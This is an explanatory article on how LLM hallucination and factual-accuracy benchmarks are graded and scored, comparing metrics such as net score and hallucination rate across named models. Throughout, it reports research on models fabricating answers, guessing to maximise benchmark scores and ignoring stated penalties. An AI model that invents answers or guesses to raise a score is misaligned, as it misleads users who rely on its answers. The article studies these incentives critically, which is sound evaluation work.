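A tester can also use an ordinary program to compare numbers. It gives the same grade every time, but it recognises only the formats its author thought of. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, measured how much this can distort results. The test consists of 3,600 short word problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, so errors come from calculation and notation, not memory. Many problems also appear in other forms with the same answer, for example with 8,230 written as 8.23 × 10³, 0.5 as 1/2, or 2 metres as 200 centimetres.

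Each model had to end with a line that gave a number and a unit. The program could read scientific notation in the form programmers use, such as 1.494e4, but not in the usual form, such as 1.494 × 10⁴. The instructions to the models didn't mention this. Atta-Duncan graded the replies strictly, then again after a fixed set of repairs that converted the usual form into the readable one and removed stray formatting. The table gives the results for the 1,000 problems that used scientific notation. Two rows are for the same model, compressed to different degrees.

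| Model | Correct, strict reading | Correct after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, more compressed | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, less compressed | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% |

By the strict reading, Mistral Small 4 gets almost everything wrong and ranks last of the five models, but after the repairs it ranks first. Most of the remaining failures by the two larger Qwen models were replies cut off by the length limit. Readers who saw only the strict scores would have concluded that these models could not do simple addition with large numbers.

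Notation also caused some real errors. The models got 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems right in standard form. When Atta-Duncan counted a problem as right only if a model answered every version correctly, the range fell to 84.8% to 98.1%, even after the repairs. Several models did worse with fractions, but the largest drop was Mistral's, on problems that used smaller units.

In one of these problems, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model has to give the total length in metres. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered 3,630 metres, 100 times the correct 36.3. The program could read this reply, which was in exactly the requested format. Mistral made 301 errors on the 1,000 problems with converted units. In 265 of them its answer was off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000, and a check on format alone would have accepted those answers.

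A language model used as a grader can read 1.494 × 10⁴ without special instructions, though it may apply a numerical limit inconsistently. Artificial Analysis combines the two methods in its test of data analysis. A language model grades every answer, and a program then checks whether the number equals the key in the same units and at the requested precision. If it does, the answer passes even if the language model marked it wrong. The program can never fail an answer, so one written in a notation it can't read keeps the language model's grade. For the same reason, the program can't correct the language model when it wrongly accepts an answer such as 3,630 metres.

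Unit errors can also look like fabrication on a closed-book test. The 24.8 million Btu per short ton in the question about coal coke equals about 28.8 gigajoules per metric ton. A model that had learned the metric figure and wrote "28.8 million Btu per short ton" would have remembered a real number and attached the wrong unit, but the grader would mark the answer incorrect, just like an invented number. A tester could find some of these cases by checking whether a wrong answer becomes right after a common unit conversion or a shift of the decimal point. If the tester tried enough conversions, though, some invented numbers would match by chance.

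## What the scores count

Once every reply has a grade, a tester can use only the total for each grade. Every published score combines these totals, and a model can lead on one score and rank near the bottom on another.

### Six formulas

In the table, c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct answers, i incorrect answers, a abstentions and N all questions. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so p is zero there. The last column gives the probability of being correct above which a guess has a higher expected score than an abstention.

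| Score | Formula | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ N | Above zero |
| Attempt rate | (N − a) ÷ N | Anything, even zero |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | c ÷ (N − a) | Above the model's current score |
| F-score | 2c ÷ (2N − a) | Above half the model's current score |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) ÷ N | Above 50% |
| Hallucination rate | i ÷ (p + i + a) | Never |

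A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both count as zero towards accuracy. A model that guesses at 365 birthdays it doesn't know will get about one right, which raises its accuracy slightly even though about 364 of the dates it gave are false. Artificial Analysis (2025) said it penalises wrong answers because scores without a penalty encourage developers to build models that attempt every question.

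The attempt rate measures only how often a model answers. Accuracy among attempted questions is closer to what a user wants to know, since it is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the model is right. But a model can easily inflate this score by declining questions when its confidence is low. If it answers only the question it is most confident about and gets it right, it scores 100%.

SimpleQA's F-score is meant to keep a model from scoring well by answering very little. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, which is 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y) for two numbers x and y. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, and accuracy on all questions is low when a model answers few of them. But the F-score still encourages a lot of guessing. The best model in Haas and colleagues' results had an F-score of 55.6%, so any guess with more than a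 27.8% chance of being right would have raised it in expectation. For the weakest model, whose F-score was 11.1%, the threshold was under 6%.

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A score of zero can mean that a model answered everything and was right half the time, or that it never answered. Wei and colleagues had suggested a penalty for errors without fixing its size. Jackson and colleagues adopted the idea, and say a later version might deduct half a point per error instead of a whole one. Guessing would then raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three, and a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25.

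The hallucination rate is the only score in the table that a guess can never improve. A model with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a rate of 10/50, or 20%, because the denominator counts only wrong answers and abstentions. Replacing one abstention with a wrong answer raises the rate to 11/50, or 22%. Replacing it with a correct answer also raises the rate, to 10/49, or 20.4%, because the denominator shrinks by one.

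### Two models from 2025

In September 2025, Haas and colleagues published results for 13 models on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. Newer models have since replaced all 13, but two of them show how much the results depend on the choice of score. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and had an accuracy of 55.3%. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and had an accuracy of 19.2%.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
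|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 436 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 |

The other scores are calculated from these counts. For example, Gemini's F-score is 2 × 553 ÷ (2,000 − 11), or 55.6%, and Opus's is 2 × 192 ÷ (2,000 − 645), or 28.3%. Haas and colleagues did not report a net score or a hallucination rate, but both can be calculated for every model from their table. The ranks below are out of 13, where first is best.

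| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank | Claude Opus 4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 1st | 19.2% | 9th |
| F-score | 55.6% | 1st | 28.3% | 7th |
| Net score | 11.7 | 1st | 2.9 | 4th |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 55.9% | 1st | 54.1% | 2nd |
| Hallucination rate | 97.5% | 11th | 20.2% | 1st |

Opus moves from ninth to first with the same answers. When Opus and Gemini answered, they were right about equally often. They differed mainly on the questions they couldn't answer correctly. Gemini gave a wrong answer to 436 of its 447, and Opus to 163 of its 808.

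Which model was more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini gave 361 more correct answers than Opus and 273 more wrong ones, so Opus is more useful if an error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (361 ÷ 273). The net score sets that ratio at exactly 1, a judgement that not every user will share. It penalises errors too heavily for a pub quiz and far too lightly for questions about drug doses.

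The two hallucination rates in the table are not comparable with those on AA-Omniscience. That test uses different questions, and its prompt includes an instruction to models that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

### The latest AA-Omniscience results

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and net score on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Artificial Analysis lists the model at several effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

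| Claude Fable 5.2 setting | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max, Default Fallback | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |
| Xhigh, Default Fallback | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% |
| High, Default Fallback | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% |

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which at maximum effort is 79 − 67, or 12%. The model failed to answer 100 − 79, or 21%, of the questions correctly. These include the 9% on which it abstained or gave a partially correct answer. Its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

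Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates on the same page, both 4%. When they don't answer correctly, they almost always decline or give a partial answer, whereas Fable in the same situation gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement in overall ability to fewer hallucinations.

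Fable, which has the most knowledge as far as this test measures it, has a hallucination rate about 14 times that of the most cautious models. Whether it is more or less reliable than they are depends on the score used. Fable has the better net score, even after losing a point for every error, because it gets so many more questions right.

### What a rate of 4% means

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% hallucination rate is a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not of all the questions it was asked. People often read a hallucination rate as the chance that an answer is false. Voss (2026), for example, writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time".

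Carbon gave wrong answers to roughly 1.4% to 2.3% of all questions. According to Voss, it got at least 45% right. Three settings of Fable hold the top three places, so Carbon's net score can't be above about 64, which limits its accuracy to about 66%. It therefore failed to answer between 34% and 55% of the questions correctly, and 4.2% of those failures were wrong answers. The same misreading would be much worse for Fable, because "hallucinates 57% of the time" would describe a model that gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions.

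The hallucination rate is never lower than the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, since it divides the same errors by a smaller number. But it can be well below the share of a model's *answers* that are wrong, as two models from Jackson and colleagues' original results in November 2025 show.

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16% | 39% |
| Hallucination rate | 26% | 81% |
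| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 49% |
| Wrong, of answers marked correct or incorrect | 58% | 56% |

When Haiku and GPT-5 gave definite answers to these questions, both were wrong more often than right, at almost the same rate. Haiku had a lower hallucination rate because it answered less often, but a user who saw only that rate might expect its answers to be about three times as trustworthy as GPT-5's.

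### A different denominator for each model

Every model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is a share of the same 3,000 questions. Its hallucination rate is a share of only the questions it failed to answer correctly. That is about 630 questions for Fable at maximum effort and 1,800 for a model with 40% accuracy, probably including many that were easy for Fable.

Models don't guess equally often on every kind of question. Suppose two models have the same habits: both invent an answer 20% of the time when they don't know a name and 80% of the time when they don't know a date. Each takes a test of 1,000 questions and knows 500 of the answers. For simplicity, all of their guesses are wrong.

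| | Unknown names | Unknown dates | Invented answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 32% |
| Model B | 100 | 400 | 20 + 320 = 340 | 68% |

Model B's rate is more than twice as high, although model B is no more likely than model A to guess when both lack the same knowledge. The rates differ because the models lack different knowledge. A tester with the individual replies could reduce this problem by comparing the models only on questions that both failed to answer correctly, but the published rates are not enough to do this.

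Learning also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, which is the number of questions the model doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines 400 has a rate of 100/500, or 20%. If further training teaches it the answers to 300 of the questions it declined, and it still makes the same 100 errors, the rate rises to 100/200, or 50%, even though the model has improved. Its net score rises from 40 to 70.

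The rate is uninformative at the extremes. A model that answers 2,999 of 3,000 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that declines all 3,000 has no incorrect answers, so its rate is 0 ÷ 3,000, or zero, the best possible result. LFM3-1.7B, third on the current list at 8%, may be a less extreme case. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), which is tiny by current standards. Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models tend to know less, so its low rate probably reflects a great many refusals.

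Total abstention does less well on the other scores. Accuracy and the F-score are both zero, and accuracy among attempted questions is undefined (0 ÷ 0). The net score is also zero, which would have placed fourth among 36 models when AA-Omniscience came out. None of those models came close to total abstention. The lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. Fable now has a net score of 67, so zero is far below the top.

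The hallucination rate's odd behaviour also affects the better-known Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a 100-point combination of nine tests. One of these is AA-Omniscience, which contributes up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. Fable at maximum effort earns about 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate, or 10 in total. If it learned the correct answers to the 9% of questions on which it had abstained or been partially correct, its accuracy would rise to 88%. But its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because every question left in the denominator would be one it got wrong. It would then earn 8.8 points for accuracy and none for its hallucination rate, losing more than a point overall despite knowing 270 more answers and making no new mistakes.

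A model that learned that much would probably also correct some of its errors, which would lower the rate. The example still shows that the two parts of the index can move in opposite directions. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for not hallucinating, which is half of Fable's score.

### Why use the rate at all

Of the six scores, the hallucination rate comes closest to measuring fabrication. It measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, which can include making one up. Accuracy mostly measures how much a model knows. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, respectively.

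Like a plain count of wrong answers, the rate only approximates fabrication, and invented answers that happen to be right lower it. If a model doesn't know 400 answers, invents 200 of them and gets 5% of those right, its rate is 190/390, or 49%, although it fabricated 50% of the time. With yes-or-no questions, half the invented answers would be right, and the rate would be 100/300, or 33%.

The rate is also useful for choosing a model to use with search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge and a low rate may suit such work, because it can look up an answer when it detects that it lacks one. For that purpose, Haiku's low accuracy matters less than its tendency to decline questions it can't answer.

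It can also show how behaviour changes from one model to the next. In September 2026, before the test's revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. These figures mean that the number of wrong answers fell by more than two fifths, whatever the two accuracies were. If accuracy had dropped sharply, the lower rate might just have meant that the new model was refusing questions it could have answered.

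For this reason, the hallucination rate makes sense only next to accuracy. The two together are also enough to recover the net score:

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

with accuracy in percent and the rate as a fraction. For GPT-5, that is 39 − 0.81 × 61, or about −10, and for Grok 4 it is 39 − 0.64 × 61, or about zero. The reverse doesn't work, because many combinations of accuracy and hallucination rate give the same net score.

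### How precise the scores are

A test contains only some of the questions its designers could have written, and another selection would have given slightly different scores. If a model gets a share s of n unrelated questions right, the typical sampling error is

√(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

and the score will be within about twice that distance of the true value 95% of the time. The error is largest when the share is 50%, so the table uses that value.

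| Questions counted | Number | Typical error, in points | 95% range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | 0.6 | ±1.3 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 0.9 | ±1.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| v1.1 questions that Fable failed to answer correctly | 630 | 2.0 | ±3.9 |
| Average v1.1 topic | 71 | 5.9 | ±12 |
| The same share of failures within one topic | 15 | 13 | ±25 |

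Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so six times as many questions make it only about 2.4 times smaller. Halving AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000 therefore made the error only about 1.4 times larger.

The hallucination rate is less precise than accuracy on the same test because it uses only some of the questions. The loss of precision is tolerable for Fable, and sampling error could not explain the gap between 57% and 4%. It could, however, explain the order of Carbon and Argon, both at 4%. Hallucination rates for a single topic are nearly useless for a model this accurate.

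In the 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36-point lead over Opus in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but its lead in accuracy among attempted questions, 55.9% to 54.1%, could be chance. Opus attempted only 355 questions, so its score on that second measure has a typical sampling error of 2.6 points, against 1.6 for Gemini. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the difference is √(2.6² + 1.6²), or about 3.1 points, which is well above the 1.8-point lead.

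That calculation slightly overstates the typical error of the difference when models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. The error then depends on how often exactly one of the two is right. Fable's accuracy is 79% at maximum effort and 78% one setting lower, a difference of about 30 questions. If exactly one setting was right on only 90 questions, with 60 favoring maximum effort and 30 favoring the lower setting, the typical error of the difference would be √90 ÷ 3,000, or 0.3 points, and the lead would be convincing. If there were 900 such questions, the error would be 1 point, and the lead could easily be luck. The published totals don't show how many there were.

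Running the test again doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found that the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be less than half a point on the published scale. They concluded that one run was enough, but every run used the same questions, so they measured only how much a model's replies vary from run to run. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the leading model at the time, with 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8, the error from the choice of questions was about 1.1 points, at least twice the variation between runs.

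The hallucination rate becomes less precise as models get more accurate, because fewer questions are left in the denominator. At 95% accuracy, only 150 of the 3,000 questions would be left, and the rate could be off by 8 points in either direction. To measure it as precisely as Fable's, a test of the same difficulty would need 12,600 questions.

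## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

On a test scored by accuracy, guessing an unknown birthday can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues prove the general case in *Nature*. If abstaining earns nothing and some specific answer would earn the point, at least one answer has some chance of being right, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance. The short proof applies to any model, including one with a search tool. It doesn't cover tests about things that don't exist, because a model earns credit on those by declining to answer.

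### The guessing threshold

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, a model that gives it can expect

p − L × (1 − p)

points. This is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L, so the answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above

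t = L ÷ (1 + L)

The table shows this threshold for four penalties, and the expected score of answers with different chances of being right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 1 in 365 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A penalty of 1 gives the net score. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but that is a misprint, since the paper's formula gives 3.

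A tester can also give zero points for an error and t points for an abstention. If abstaining earns 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this version into the first, so the incentives are identical. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their main experiment because they find it easier to understand.

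Some exams for people work this way. *Paper close reading*, a LessWrong post about the preprint, gives the example of the American SAT, which before 2016 deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. The threshold was 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among five options. A blind guess therefore gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option was better off guessing.

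### Hidden penalties, general advice and open rubrics

Students who took the SAT knew its penalty for wrong answers. If only the grader knows the penalty, a model has to choose its own confidence threshold for answering. For example, a model that judges its own chances accurately might take a test of 1,000 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 400 questions, 60% on each of another 300 and 20% on each of the remaining 300. Its score out of 100 depends on which questions it answers.

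| Questions answered | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| The 700 with a 60% or 95% chance | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| The 400 with a 95% chance | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

No row is best in every column. So if the designer doesn't tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, the model's score depends on both what it knows and whether its usual willingness to guess happens to suit that penalty.

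AA-Omniscience's prompt gives only the general advice that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues describe this as an instruction to answer only when confident, but the prompt doesn't specify how confident or mention the penalty for an error. The advice holds for any penalty above zero. The model in the example would go against it by answering everything, but could follow it and still decline the 60% questions, which would lower its net score by six points. The result therefore depends partly on how a model interprets "know".

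Kalai and colleagues call a question an *open rubric* if it states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. For the net score, they suggest adding to the question that a right answer receives 1 and a wrong one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A model can then use a different row of the table for each penalty. An open rubric measures both knowledge and whether the model can estimate its chances of being right and act on the stated penalty. The tester can check this by comparing results across several penalties, without asking the model for a probability.

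An instruction in the prompt can change which of two models has the higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it had the higher accuracy despite making almost four times as many errors. When the prompt ruled out abstaining, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by about 62 points, while its right answers rose by 6 points and its wrong answers by 56. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, which suggests that most of its earlier abstentions were sensible.

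### A consistency check on 4,326 questions

Kalai and colleagues wanted to see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces fabrication. In February 2026, they gave all of SimpleQA's questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check in which each model answered a question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. The first answer stood if they did, and otherwise the reply became "I don't know". The researchers scored the models with and without the check, both with an ordinary prompt and with an open rubric.

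The table shows average scores out of 100, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

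The first column is ordinary accuracy. The check lowered it for every model, because a model abstains when its two answers disagree, even if one of them is right. The gap between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which fell from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Per 100 questions, the check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones, but accuracy reflects only the loss of right answers. Across the four models, the check removed between about two and four wrong answers for every right one.

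With the open rubric, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. The improvement at zero penalty comes from a change in the method. Abstaining is pointless there, so when the model's two answers disagreed, Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better one instead of declining to answer. A developer who always used the original check would still lose accuracy. They argue, correctly, that a system can switch between the two versions only if the question includes the scoring rule, but the switch means the experiment compares two different methods in the zero-penalty column.

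The check also raised scores when the prompt didn't mention the penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. For three of the models, the gain was larger than when the prompt stated the penalty, seemingly because stating it had already made these models more careful. The added instruction alone raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22, about as much as the check raised it with an ordinary prompt.

### Scores below zero

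At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's definite answers were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence.

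Errors in the answer key make the result at a penalty of 9 harder to interpret. A model that is right on 95% of its answers should average 0.5 points per answer. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, roughly the rate OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, the model appears to be right only about 92% of the time and averages about 0.2, so the key must be very accurate when the penalty is heavy. The negative scores at a penalty of 3 are better evidence, because the same errors would lower the model's score there only from 0.80 to about 0.69.

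A model can score below zero because it overestimates its chance of being right or because it doesn't apply the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these causes in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All 12 scored below zero at a threshold of 75%. Moon then showed the models a candidate answer, told them the exact probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under a stated threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so they barely used the threshold even when given the probability.

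Moon also found that wording can raise abstention without making a model follow the rule. At the 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. After Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, abstention fell by less than one point when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, though it should have increased. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. A tester who used only one threshold could easily mistake the jump to 91% for a response to the penalty.

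Larger models have given mixed results. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions, with stated penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At that penalty, a model should guess only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still gave wrong answers to more than 10% of the questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose. Moon reports that in the earlier *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), which stated the points for right, wrong and refused answers to multiple-choice questions, models refused more as the penalty grew but didn't follow the best strategy.

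Kalai and colleagues' four models responded more clearly than most of these. They were newer than many of the others and answered questions of pure recall, where a missing answer may be easier to detect than a calculation mistake. The prompts also differed, and given Moon's result, that difference can't be ruled out as the explanation.

### Whether tests keep fabrication going

Kalai and colleagues also argue that accuracy scores help explain why models still fabricate after years of work on the problem. Their proof shows only how to maximise a score. Their explanation of how real models behave also depends on the claims that influential tests mostly score an error the same as an abstention, and that companies train and choose models to do well on those tests.

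They have good evidence about the tests. In mid-2025 they examined ten that were prominent on public leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to unhelpful replies and 5 or 6 to fair replies that contain hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer. Since then, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has begun to reward a low hallucination rate, but with at most 5 of its 100 points.

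The evidence about companies is weaker. The *Nature* experiment shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to reject the consistency check, but it doesn't show that any developer did. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess.

Training experiments show that rewards affect guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles and changed only the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got under 2% wrong, and declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. The researchers also trained a single model with varying penalties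 stated in the prompt, as an open rubric would require. This model declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but the effect was weak, and it didn't match the models that were each trained with one fixed penalty.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar change on factual questions. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B as much for expressing uncertainty as for answering correctly. This corresponds to a threshold of 100% in the formula above, so the best strategy would be never to answer. The model still answered some questions because the training also penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55.2%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. After training, it got about 18% of all the questions right and 27% wrong, whereas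 before training it had been wrong on most of them.

These results support the view that rewarding only correct answers in training encourages fabrication, but they don't show that developers use such rewards because of leaderboards. Developers may use them because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else is the simplest to program. If so, new scoring rules on public tests would change little until developers changed their training as well.

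*Paper close reading*, whose author had read only the preprint's abstract and introduction, raises two other objections. First, the people and models who judge replies during training don't know every fact, so they sometimes reward a plausible invention over an honest "I don't know". That would sustain fabrication even if every public test penalised errors. Second, leading models have been hallucinating less while their test scores have kept rising, which is odd if the pursuit of scores sustains the problem.

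The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a model that learns more facts can become more accurate and make fewer errors at the same time. But the theory has more trouble explaining GPT-5-mini. OpenAI released it even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than o4-mini's, mostly because it abstained much more often. So at least one company has accepted lower accuracy on a well-known test in exchange for fewer errors. Public scores probably encourage guessing, but how much of the problem they cause is unknown.

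Other research looks for the cause inside the model. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly ten models leaned towards starting an answer and towards starting an abstention. The balance between the two distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Early parts of the network pushed towards an answer, and later parts pushed back too weakly. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. It is compatible with the argument about incentives, since training that rewards guessing could leave the later parts too weak to prevent an answer. But their questions had no definitive answer or lacked necessary information, so the finding may not carry over to facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

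Better incentives would not stop every wrong answer either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that incorrect responses are not always random guesses. If a model has learned a false date and is 95% sure of it, it still has reason to answer even with a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. The right threshold also varies with the question, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A model that follows every open rubric perfectly could still choose badly when it has to judge the stakes itself. GPT-5-mini abstained 63% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 1.5% of the time when told to guess, and the first figure is a better guide to what users who specify no threshold would get.

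## How much precision an answer claims

A model that knows only the year of a person's birth can give just the year instead of guessing the full date or abstaining. Models often add a day and month anyway, and this unsupported detail is *fabricated precision*. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, describe the error as "generating more detailed responses than their knowledge can support".

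When asked several times in December 2023 for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, ChatGPT gave answers that included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958. The model had apparently learned the year but invented each day and month.

The same thing can happen inside a single number. A model writes a long figure a few digits at a time, and it may have learned the first digits well but not the last ones. The answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle looks like such a case, since the answer key gives 2,111,578. A reader can't tell from the finished number which digits the model had learned.

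### What 24.8, 25 and "about 25" imply

Suppose a model has learned only that burning a short ton of coal coke releases between 23 and 27 million Btu, and has no reason to prefer any value in that range. It could answer 24.8, 25 or "about 25". These answers are almost the same number but imply very different ranges.

| Answer | Values it covers | Chance that the true value is among them |
|---|---|---|
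| 24.8 | 24.75 to 24.85 | 2.5% |
| 25, rounded to a whole number | 24.5 to 25.5 | 25% |
| 25, rounded to a multiple of five | 22.5 to 27.5 | 100% |
| "About 25" | No fixed limits | Depends on the reader |

The model's knowledge supports only an answer of about 25. If it answers 24.8, the decimal is fabricated, even though 24.8 happens to be the correct answer in AA-Omniscience.

The word "about" has no agreed range. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a mathematical account of words such as "around", suggests that a listener who hears "around" with a round number should consider nearby values more likely than distant ones. A listener who hears a count of "around 18" can also infer that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, because 18 isn't a round number.

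Readers have to judge from context how loosely to take a plain 25. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review research on how people do this in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. Speakers round to multiples of five or ten for simplicity, or because they don't know the exact value, so listeners usually take such numbers as approximate. They take 52 as exact because it isn't a round number. Rounding 52 to 50 is therefore usually acceptable, but saying 52 when the true number is 50 may seem misleading.

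Linguists call the range of values that a number can loosely stand for its *pragmatic halo*. According to *TabVer* (2024), a method for checking claims against tables, multiples of five and ten generally have a larger halo than other numbers. The halo also depends on the setting. Someone might accept "100" for a true count of 101 in conversation but reject it in a scientific article.

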